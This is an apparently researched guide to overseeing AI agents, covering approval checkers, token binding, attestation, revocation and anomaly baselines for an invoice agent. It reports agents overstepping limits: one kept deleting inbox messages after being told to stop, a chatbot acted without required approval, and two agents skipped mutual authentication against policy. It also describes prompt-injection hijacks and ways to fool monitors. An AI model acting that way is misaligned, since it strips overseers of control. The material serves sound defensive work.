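The simplest automatic approval uses a fixed list. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without asking. In auto mode, a second model then judges riskier actions in the user's place. In Anthropic's first tests, this check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

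The same check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature from OpenAI. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with this feature, and that the automated reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks. Like the 93% figure, this approval rate means little without knowing what share of those actions were dangerous.

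An independent test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

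The difference probably arises because Anthropic's planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas these were routine commands aimed at the wrong target, in a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous requests. A wrong payment looks much more like the second kind. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. The invoice agent's low-risk actions are few and predictable, so a fixed list of them should be enough.

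### Adding a second approver

For high-stakes actions, the six agencies recommend approval by several agents as well as a person. They give no measurements, but the benefit of adding a second human approver would depend on how often each person approves unsafe requests. If each approved 24.2% of them, the rate with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, and their mistakes were independent, about 6% would get past both. If each approved 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 75% would. The real figures would probably be higher, because both people see the same screen and each may rely on the other.

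Two careful approvers may also disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The company should therefore decide in advance that either approver can stop a payment.

It can also test whether reviewers check proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, then planting incorrect proposals that software will block before they take effect. The finance team could plant a draft payment of £9,400 against a £4,900 invoice. If reviewers keep releasing such drafts, the agent is in practice paying invoices unsupervised.

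### Why the agent can't choose when to ask

The agencies want a system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a fraudster could hide an instruction telling it not to ask. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked may wrongly conclude that it already has permission. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

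Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Anthropic's auto mode avoids one version of this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the checker, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

Designers also know rules that neither the agent nor a checker can work out. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang, Zhou and colleagues studied, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files, which environment and which project the user meant, the checkers missed 8–26% of the recorded out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these rules, none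 proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so a company's own rules would be less complete.

Even when given the rules, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. In 15 of those cases, it mentioned in its explanation that the action was small, limited or reversible. The company's policy therefore needs to require the checker to apply the prohibitions before it considers reversibility. Otherwise, a checker could let the invoice agent edit a supplier's record because somebody can change it back.

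## Re-checking identity and authority during a run

The invoice agent's harness proves its identity when it starts, and the authorization server checks that the agent may act for Amina Yusuf when she gives it a task. The run may then continue for hours. Meanwhile, a thief could copy the agent's token, an intruder could alter the agent's software, finance could put a supplier's payments on hold, or Amina could leave the company. Continuous authentication should catch such changes before the agent's next action.

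### Why checks on people don't carry over

For an employee, continuous authentication usually combines several kinds of evidence. Software can compare the employee's typing rhythm with that of earlier sessions, since people's timing is fairly stable. It can check that the laptop is still the one the company issued and has its security updates. It can also require a new login, perhaps with a fingerprint, after a few hours or before a sensitive action.

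An agent has no fingerprint or typing rhythm to check. Otsuka and colleagues add that anyone with access to an agent's files can copy it and its keys, and that cryptography can't distinguish the copies. Many agents also run for less time than an ordinary login session lasts. Asking an agent to log in again proves little, because the agent and a stolen copy would both enter the saved password correctly. A restart can also make the genuine agent look like a different one, since it may come back with a new process, a new token and no memory of its earlier work.

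The company can still re-check four things.

| Question | Evidence | A change it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender hold the agent's key? | A new signature | A thief has copied the token |
| Is the expected software running? | Attestation | An intruder has altered the harness |
| Does the delegation still stand? | The user's account and request | Amina has left or cancelled the job |
| Is this request still allowed? | Current policy and business records | The supplier's payments are on hold |

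### How much a stolen token is worth

Suppose a thief copies the agent's bearer token and makes 40 calls a minute with it. If the token lasts *T* minutes and the theft happens at a random moment, half of its life remains on average, so

*average calls* = 40 × *T* / 2

| Token | Average time left | Average calls | Most calls possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute bearer token | 30 minutes | 1,200 | 2,400 |
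| 5-minute bearer token | 2.5 minutes | 100 | 200 |
| Sender-constrained token, thief lacks the key | None | 0 | 0 |

Shortening the credential's lifetime from 60 minutes to five cuts the number of calls a thief can make by a factor of 12. An agent that runs continuously would then renew its credential 288 times a day instead of 24, which is little extra work. But a thief can still do plenty of harm with 100 calls, and if the agent has all of a clerk's permissions, releasing a payment would take only one.

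The calculation also assumes a single theft. A thief with lasting access to the machine could copy each new token as it arrived and keep making 40 calls a minute, whatever the token lifetime. If the thief steals an API key that never expires, there is no upper limit on the number of calls until somebody notices the theft.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a software package stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. It also cites a survey of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

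### Tying a token to a key

A sender-constrained token is useless without a matching secret key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one standard way to make such a token. The invoice agent would use it as follows.

1. The harness creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which anyone may see.
2. It asks the authorization server for a token and includes a short proof signed with the private key.
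3. The server issues a token containing a fingerprint of the public key.
4. For every call, the harness signs a new proof. The proof contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The accounting system checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. It also checks that the proof is recent, fits this request and has a number it hasn't seen before.

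A thief who has only the token fails at the last step, as does one who intercepts an old proof and resends it. But the proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, so it can't be used to check whether the harness sent a draft for £4,900 or £9,400.

Mutual TLS is another way to tie a token to a key. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server has to present a certificate. With mutual TLS, the harness presents one too, and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, a standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, specifies how the authorization server then binds the token to that certificate. The accounting system accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

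The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and from agents to services. But the harness proves that it holds its key when a connection opens, not with each call. If the connection stays open all day, the proof may be hours old, so the company should close connections regularly. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that if a call passes through a gateway, the accounting system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. They describe a draft standard that adds a signed proof to each request, much as DPoP does, so that the accounting system can still identify the agent. The payments company Block already runs a combination of SPIFFE, this kind of proof and OAuth in production.

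With either method, the key needs better protection than the token. If both are in the same folder, a thief will take both. Secure hardware can sign with a key without revealing it, which prevents copying, but malicious software on the same machine may still be able to request signatures.

### Checking the software

Attestation can reveal that someone has altered the harness since the company approved it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the standard roles: an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that judges it and a relying party that acts on the result. A check of the invoice agent might go as follows.

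1. The verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. Secure hardware on the agent's machine has recorded a fingerprint of each component as it loaded. It signs those fingerprints together with the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list the company has approved.
4. If they match, the authorization server, as the relying party, issues the next short-lived token. If they don't, the agent gets no new token and soon loses access.

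The company has to approve new fingerprints before each software update, or the genuine agent will fail the check. It can measure the harness and the standing instructions, which are on its own machines, but the model probably runs on a provider's servers, where the company can't measure it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a research platform that extends the protection to the graphics processor running the model, though a customer would need the provider to offer something similar.

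Kurtz and Krawiecka also suggest measuring an agent's tools at the start of a session, so that a service could confirm that the agent has those tools and no others. This would suit the invoice agent, whose three tools never change. They call the idea speculative. It also would not show that the tools are safe in combination.

The harness should run all these checks, not the model. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy. The experimenters concluded that the models had treated the policy as negotiable.

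### When an old "allow" stays in force

A valid key and unmodified software don't show that a request is still permitted. The six agencies illustrate this with an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on saved authorization decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation hasn't separated them properly.

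Checking every request would not help if the policy decision point applied the same broad grant each time, because it would return the same "allow". To stop the attacker, it would need information about the compromise or a rule that depends on the request. For example, it could permit a change to a customer's account only if that customer has an open ticket about it.

Saving decisions makes a system faster, so the company may want to allow it for some calls. But if the harness reuses decisions for ten minutes and the agent makes 40 calls a minute, up to 400 calls could go through under the old rules after they change. That may be acceptable for reading purchase orders but not for drafting payments.

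An authorization can also become outdated while the approved action waits in a queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, cites an example from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. A procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead under the old authorization. OWASP recommends reauthorizing each action and setting a time limit on permissions.

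Shajari's remedy is to number each version of an agent's authority. Suppose a trading agent queues an order under version 41. Before the order reaches the market, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. A final software check rejects the order because it carries the old number, and the order then needs a full new authorization.

The evidence behind an agent's authority can also stop applying to the work the agent is doing. Suppose the company tested the invoice agent on typed invoices and a supplier starts sending handwritten ones. The test results are still correct, but they no longer justify letting the agent draft payments for that supplier. Under Shajari's approach, the company could require approval for each of those drafts until it has run new tests, even though the agent, its key and its software are unchanged.

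In Shajari's tests with a simulated broker, a local gateway rejected orders that carried an old version number. He did not test whether the system could stop an order if the agent's authority changed in the instant between the final check and the trade. To close that gap, the receiving system must check the agent's authority and make the change in one indivisible step. For the invoice agent, the accounting system should check for a payment hold as part of releasing the money, even if it already checked when the agent created the draft.

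### How news of a revocation travels

Suppose Amina leaves at 11:00 and the company closes her account. The agent's token may keep working, because the accounting system can check its signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standards let services warn each other of such events. One of these standards, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes that should reduce or end access. The warning would travel roughly like this:

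1. The accounting system and the harness subscribe to events from the identity provider, the service that manages the company's logins.
2. An administrator closes Amina's account.
3. The identity provider sends each subscriber a signed message that identifies the account and the change.
4. The accounting system verifies the message and refuses any token with Amina as its subject, including those with the invoice agent as the actor.
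5. The harness stops the run.

This works only if the token names Amina. If the agent had signed in with a shared service account, the accounting system would have nothing to match with the message.

Signals speed up the response to a stolen token but don't help anyone notice the theft. If nobody notices for 20 minutes, a thief making 40 calls a minute will have made 800, and a signal that takes 15 seconds to arrive allows ten more. A service that doesn't subscribe to the signals, or misses one, will accept the token until it expires, so the company still needs short token lifetimes.

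### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed combining most of these checks in one design, modelled on passkeys. A passkey replaces a password with a separate secret key for each website, often held in secure hardware. The browser allows each key to be used only for its own site, so a fake site can't trick the user into signing in. But a person has to approve each use, for example with a fingerprint, so an agent working alone can't use a passkey.

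In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys, one for each service. A person first signs a "mandate" with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

1. The accounting system sends a new random challenge.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this service and action and hasn't expired.
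3. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone. The person's approval covers only that action.
4. The authenticator signs the challenge, the service's address, the action, a fingerprint of the mandate and a counter that rises each time. The harness takes the address from the live connection, so the model can't substitute another.
5. The accounting system checks all of this and issues a short-lived DPoP token.

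The counter lets the service detect a copied key. If someone cloned the key, one of the two copies would eventually send a number the service had already passed, and the service would revoke the credential. The clone could still do damage before then.

The design also grades how well the key is protected, so that a service doesn't have to understand every hardware maker's format.

| Assurance level | Protection |
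|---|---|
| AL0 | The key is in ordinary software |
| AL1 | The key is in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
| AL2 | The key is in dedicated secure hardware, but the machine's other software isn't isolated |
| AL3 | The key is in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures its harness |

The company could accept AL1 for reading purchase orders and require AL2 for drafting payments.

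On a laptop, the authenticator runs as a background service outside the agent's account and signs only for processes it started. This version typically reaches AL2. In the cloud, the authenticator runs beside the agent or in a protected enclave, releases keys only after successful attestation, and issues credentials that last for one task. This version can reach AL3. If work moves from the laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key under a mandate that can't exceed the original.

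Most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature, so the authenticator in the laptop version has to identify the process in software. An attacker with administrator rights could make it identify the wrong one.

Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version, so there are no test results. From his own reading of reports on five real incidents, he judged that the design would have blocked three and contained two. Nobody knows how much delay it would add or how often it would lock out a genuine agent. The counter might cause problems, for example, if an agent makes several calls at once and they arrive out of order.

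### AgentDID's check of live state

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and timed a system for agents that belong to different organisations and share no identity provider, such as a company's invoice agent and a supplier's billing agent. Each agent has an identifier registered on a blockchain and signed credentials that describe its model and tools. One agent checks the other's identifier and credentials, then tests its current state in two ways.

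The readiness probe is a small task with new inputs and a deadline. In one example, the agent must summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and calculate the text's fingerprint with another. A correct answer given on time shows that the agent is online and that its model and tools work.

In the context check, both agents calculate a fingerprint of their conversation so far, and the agent under test signs its own fingerprint. If the fingerprints differ, one of the agents has lost or changed part of the history, perhaps because of a restart.

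A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once. Checking identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long. The context check took less than a second. At 40 calls a minute, calls are 1.5 seconds apart, so a full check is too slow to run before each one. One check for each of 1,000 invoices would add under four hours of waiting a month, which a finance team could accept.

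Ganesan's design checks whether an action is backed by a protected key and a person's mandate, while AgentDID checks whether the other agent is working and remembers the same conversation. AgentDID's check would be useful after a restart, but it is weaker against an attacker. Xu and colleagues offer a proof that an agent can't fake its state, arguing that it would have to forge a signature or find two histories with the same fingerprint. A compromised agent would need to do neither, because it has its own signing key. It could keep a clean copy of the conversation, sign that copy's fingerprint and act on something else. It could also pass the probe, which tests whether it is working, by giving the task to another program. The experiments measured speed and cost but didn't test resistance to attacks like these.

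### A hijacked agent has the right key

Suppose the invoice agent reads a fraudster's hidden instruction at 10:14. Its next call still comes from the same harness, with the same key, for the same user. The table compares that call with two other attacks, assuming the company requires every check.

| Check | Thief with a copied token | Altered harness | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of the key | Fails | Passes | Passes |
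| Attestation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Delegation from Amina | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Whether this request is allowed | Depends on the request | Depends on the request | Depends on the request |

More frequent identity checks wouldn't change the last column, so only the limits on accounts and amounts could stop the hidden instruction from producing a false draft.

Checking the delegation more closely doesn't solve this either. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that can refuse any tool call not linked to a message from a verified user. Users sign their messages, and the agent's software must include the message's identifier with every call. But if Amina has asked the agent to clear the backlog, a hijacked agent can attach the identifier of her genuine message to a fraudulent draft.

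### Behaviour as proof of identity

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an agent's behaviour as part of its identity, much as typing rhythm can help identify a person. The system would profile each agent's decisions, style of interaction, use of resources and timing. It would then compare current behaviour with past behaviour and demand further proof of identity when the difference passes a threshold. The paper doesn't report how well this works. A hijacked agent could easily supply another signature, so approval from a person or a second agent, which the paper lists as options, would be more useful proof.

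*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of a trading agent's fingerprint over 30 days: a response time of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 3% and an average trade of $5,000. The system flags the response time because it exceeds the 200 milliseconds in the agent's documentation. The paper acknowledges that the cause could be either tampering or an overloaded server. Averages also rarely reveal a single bad action, since one false draft among 1,000 would barely change the invoice agent's monthly figures.

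An agent's behaviour carries some information about which model is running it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identified which of 14 models was operating a web browser from its actions on the page, scoring up to 96% on a measure that combines precision and recall. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the models behind coding agents. They gave each agent six short tasks that showed whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the specification. If the model was one of 24 they had already recorded, they named it correctly 91–99% of the time, depending on the harness.

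The method did much worse when the model might be one Wang and colleagues hadn't recorded. It correctly accepted 71–76% of samples from known models and wrongly accepted 12–15% of samples from unknown ones. As a login check, it would turn away or misidentify the genuine agent about a quarter of the time. They didn't test a model trained to imitate another, or a provider that recognises the test tasks and sends only those to the right model. They describe the results as behavioural evidence rather than attestation.

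Even a perfect fingerprint would identify the model, not the agent. Thousands of companies may use the same model as the invoice agent, and a thief could rent it too. The fingerprint also might not change if a fraudster hijacked the agent, because the same model would still be making the calls.

A test like Wang and colleagues' could still help check whether the provider is running the model named in the registry, which attestation usually can't confirm. The company could run one every month, with tasks based on invoices, and ask the provider about any lasting change. During a run, unusual behaviour is a good reason to reduce the agent's authority or call a person, but normal behaviour shouldn't give the agent access beyond what its key and current permissions already allow.

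## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

Before the company can call a run of the invoice agent unusual, it needs a description of its normal runs. To build that baseline, it has to choose what to record and whose behaviour to describe, collect runs that contain no attacks, fit a model to them and set a threshold for alerts. It has to repeat much of this work whenever the agent changes.

### What to record

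A baseline is built from trajectories, the ordered records of an agent's steps and tool calls in each run. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can log these without access to the agent's instructions or the model's reasoning, which a vendor may keep confidential. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses plans, messages between agents, and events such as retries, errors and timeouts.

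For the invoice agent, a useful record might contain the following.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Number, model version, fingerprint of the instructions | Shows which baseline applies |
| Task type | Ordinary invoice | Separates invoices from credit notes |
| Each call | Tool, arguments, time, size of the result, allowed or denied | Gives the order and volume of activity |
| Source of each argument | Order number from the email | Can reveal a value from an unexpected place |
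| Outcome | Draft created, or invoice passed to a person | Shows a change in the share of failures |

The harness should write this record, since a hijacked agent could leave things out. The source of an argument is harder to collect, because only the agent can easily report it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) asks the agent for the source of every value and then checks the answer. If the agent attributes an account number to the user's request, but the same number appears in an email it has read, the software notes the conflict.

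Most detectors work on a summary of the run. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reduces each run to ten numbers, such as how many calls it contains, how many different tools it uses, how often it repeats a call immediately and how long the tools' results are. It also counts calls that change something, which it identifies by words like "send" or "delete" in the tool's name. This method missed more than half of the tools that change something, so a company with only a few tools should label them by hand. An attacker can also influence some of these numbers, for example by choosing the length of an email that a tool returns.

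### Whose behaviour one baseline describes

A baseline could cover a single agent, every agent in the same role, one type of task or one version of the model. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection uses a baseline for each agent and flags access to unfamiliar resources and sudden increases in sign-ins. These detections all currently run offline, so they can't stop an action in progress. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw also argues for agent-specific baselines, because a volume of activity that would be alarming for an employee may be normal for an agent. Whitelaw works for Exabeam, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

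A single baseline may be too broad even for one agent. Zhang and colleagues sort normal runs into 150 groups and measure how far a new run is from the nearest group. When they replaced the groups with a single reference point, recall (the share of real attacks that a detector flags) fell by about a third.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found something similar in a simulated cloud company, although the accounts there belonged to people and conventional services rather than AI agents. When bulk data theft appeared in only one log, none of his detectors could find it without raising too many false alarms. Adding separate baselines for each account, database table and hour of the day caught 29 of the 39 cases with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about the nightly backups.

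Narrow baselines need more data. If the company handles 1,000 invoices a month and 1% are credit notes, it gets only ten credit notes a month, too few to learn much about what is normal. It could start with one baseline for ordinary invoices on the current model version and send credit notes to a person. Several subsidiaries with identical invoice agents could pool their records in one baseline for the role, provided the agents really do the same work.

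Sometimes a baseline should cover more than one agent. *AEGIS*, a monitor for agents on scientific supercomputers described in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), could detect a coordinated attack only by comparing activity across agents. Likewise, in the earlier bank-details fraud, each of the two finance agents' runs looks ordinary, but a large payment two days after a change of account may be rare.

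### Collecting clean runs

If an attack occurs during the learning period, the baseline will include it as normal behaviour. Sequeira and Iqbal therefore count a run as harmless only if nothing the agent could read contained an injected instruction. This is stricter than checking that the agent behaved well, but nobody can guarantee that a live mailbox is free of injected instructions. The company could instead replay invoices from a month that finance has already reconciled, using a test copy of the accounting system. The agent should have only its narrow grant during the replay, or the baseline may include behaviour that depends on excess access.

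The agent may take different steps each time it processes the same invoice, so replaying each invoice once isn't enough. To capture this variation, Sequeira and Iqbal supplemented 757 tasks with 3,734 reworded versions. The goal stayed the same, but the agent looked up different things.

The number of different invoices matters too. A harmless event that occurs with 1% of invoices has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 300, compared with 55% for the sample of 60 discussed earlier. Replaying the same 60 invoices five times wouldn't help, since any invoice type missing from the sample would still be missing.

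### Flagging a pair never seen before

The simplest baseline is a list of combinations already observed. Canale's version covers pairs such as a program and a network destination, and raises an alert when a new pair appears. During normal work, the invoice agent's harness might contact only the mail server, the accounting system and the model provider. Its first connection to any other address would trigger an alert.

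Pairs can also describe consecutive actions. One of Sequeira and Iqbal's checks warns when two consecutive actions have never occurred in that order in a harmless run. Their software also keeps a list of tools, arguments and values from harmless runs, such as the accounts that the draft-payment tool has paid. The list leaves out free text, such as email bodies, because it would be new almost every time.

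This method is easy to explain to whoever receives the alert. But every new supplier will look suspicious, and once a pair is on the list, the agent can repeat it a thousand times in an hour without triggering an alert.

### Measuring unusual volume

A z-score addresses the problem of volume by measuring how far a number is from its average:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the new value, *μ* is the average in the learning period and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values usually vary. Suppose ordinary invoices take 12 database reads on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A run with 30 reads scores

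*z* = (30 − 12) / 3 = 6

If the number of reads followed a bell curve, a score of 6 or more would occur about once in a billion runs. Real counts often don't follow one, because a few long invoices need far more reads than the rest. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most one run in 36 can be that far from average. A score of 6 is therefore a good reason to look at the run, but not proof of an attack. The agent may have been searching other suppliers' orders on a fraudster's behalf, or it may have been given an unusually long invoice.

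An attack during the learning period can also make later attacks look less unusual. If that period included one attack with 30 reads and 19 ordinary runs, the average would rise to 12.9 and the standard deviation to about 4.9. The next attack with 30 reads would score only 3.5.

A z-score measures how unusual a single number is, so it can't detect a false draft that takes the usual 12 reads. It can also miss an odd combination of ordinary numbers. Twenty drafts in an hour may be normal at month-end, when 20 invoices arrive, but very strange in an hour with two invoices.

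### An isolation forest on hourly activity

An isolation forest uses several measurements together. For each hour, the company could record how many invoices arrived, how many reads, drafts and denied calls the agent made, and how much data it received.

1. Take a random sample of normal hours.
2. Choose one of the numbers at random, such as drafts, and a random value at which to divide the sample.
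3. Keep dividing each part in the same way until every hour is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.
4. Build many such trees, and find the average number of divisions needed to isolate the hour in question.

Unusual hours tend to end up alone quickly. The usual score is

*score* = 2<sup>−*h*/*c*</sup>

where *h* is the average number of divisions for this hour and *c* is a reference value that depends on the sample size, about 10.2 for 256 hours. An hour that takes 10.2 divisions scores 0.5, while one that takes only four scores about 0.76. The hour with 20 drafts and two invoices would probably be isolated early, even though neither number is unusual alone.

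Canale set the alert threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores from the learning period. After an hourly alert, someone must still work out which of perhaps 300 tool calls caused it. A single fraudulent draft may barely affect the hour's totals.

### A model of successive calls

A sequence model asks which call normally comes next. With the two previous calls as context, it can estimate the probability by counting:

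*P*(next call | previous two) = times all three occurred in order / times the previous two occurred in order

Suppose that on 500 occasions in the learning period, the agent opened an email and then the matching supplier's order. It drafted a payment next in 450 cases, opened another of that supplier's orders in 45, and returned to the email in five. The probabilities of these next steps are therefore 90%, 9% and 1%. The agent never opened a different supplier's order at this point, so the model flags the call if it does so now. The narrow grant would allow that call, because the agent may read all purchase orders.

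Canale's model flags an event if it isn't among the ten most likely to follow the previous two events, provided the model has seen those two in sequence at least 20 times. This rule would be useless for the invoice agent, which has so few tools that every possible call could be in the top ten. Flagging calls that fall below a minimum probability would work better. The calls also need to include enough detail to distinguish an order that matches the invoice from someone else's order.

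His model doesn't account for time either. If the agent drafted 50 payments in a minute, each after the right sequence of calls, only a check on volume would detect the problem. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a related model to predict further ahead. It learns the probability of moving between states from 30 recorded runs of each task, then estimates whether the current run is likely to break a safety rule, so that software can intervene first.

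### How TraceAegis turns runs into rules

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that use explicit signals, such as counts and the order of calls, from monitors that interpret a run in light of its task. TraceAegis, which researchers at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group published in October 2025, does some of both. It learns templates of permitted paths and the conditions for taking each one. The example below shows roughly how it works for one of its test agents, which directs patients to hospital departments.

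1. It collects the sequence of tool calls from each normal run.
2. It arranges the tools in levels. The tools that record and analyse symptoms come first. The departments' tools share a lower level because the agent may call them in any order.
3. It splits each run into units that follow one path down the levels. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
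4. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
5. It merges rules that use the same sequence of tools, for example into "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis first checks whether a new run contains an unfamiliar path. If every path is familiar, it checks whether the conditions hold. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, the run would fail the second check, even if the same path had been correct for other patients.

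The invoice agent's normal path would run from email to purchase order to draft payment. One condition might be that the invoice, the purchase order and the draft all name the same supplier. TraceAegis could then flag a draft that follows the right steps but uses a purchase order for a different supplier.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer, which is more like the invoice agent. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path, and the rest followed a familiar path but had something wrong in their content. They compared five language models judging runs on their own with the same models working inside TraceAegis.

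The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged runs that are abnormal). If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
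| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

TraceAegis helped every model, mainly because the models missed many abnormal runs on their own. For the purchasing agent, GPT-OSS-120B found 49% of the abnormal runs on its own and 93% with TraceAegis. About half of the test runs were abnormal, so the reported precision of 94% implies that GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis also flagged about 18 of 300 normal runs, a false-positive rate of about 6%.

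Separating the tools into levels contributed most. Without the levels, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the clinic agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments. Removing the conditions lowered the score only to 0.89.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis during an exercise at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with a manipulated path. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the findings, though no single call looked malicious.

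The method suits these agents because their workflows are fairly fixed. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. When Zhang and colleagues ran TraceAegis on other benchmarks, it found 96% of the anomalies in one but only 35% in another with a wider range of failures. They were comparing it with their own system, so they may not have got the best results from it, but the gap is large.

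Clean data is especially important for TraceAegis because new runs can add relationships between tools but can't remove old ones. If a hijacked run enters the learning record, more normal runs won't dilute it, so the company has to remove the bad run and rebuild the rules.

### What Trajectory Guard learned from averaging

Trajectory Guard (Advani, 2026) is a small neural network that learns what valid runs look like instead of producing readable rules. Advani chose this design after two simpler approaches did worse.

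He began by converting each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the steps in a run. He then applied standard methods for finding outliers, including an isolation forest. The best F1 score was 0.69. Averaging dilutes an odd step. In a run of ten steps, one odd step moves the average only a tenth of the way towards itself. The average also stays the same if the steps occur in a different order.

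Next he compared each run with its task. He trained a model to give a task and its correct run similar embeddings, and flagged runs that didn't match. This raised the score to about 0.82. The method could flag, for example, a search for new apps when the task was to change a phone contract. But it still didn't account for the order of the steps, and training on one format of run could make it worse on another.

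The final version reads the steps in order. One part of the network compresses the whole run into 128 numbers, and another tries to reconstruct the original steps from them. After training on valid runs, it should reconstruct a familiar sequence well and a malformed one badly. The network learns this at the same time as the match between run and task, by minimising

*loss* = *matching loss* + 0.5 × *reconstruction loss*

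The matching loss is high when a task is closer to another task's run than to its own, and the reconstruction loss is high when the rebuilt steps differ from the real ones. In a separate comparison, matching alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75 and both together 0.92, so each detects problems that the other misses.

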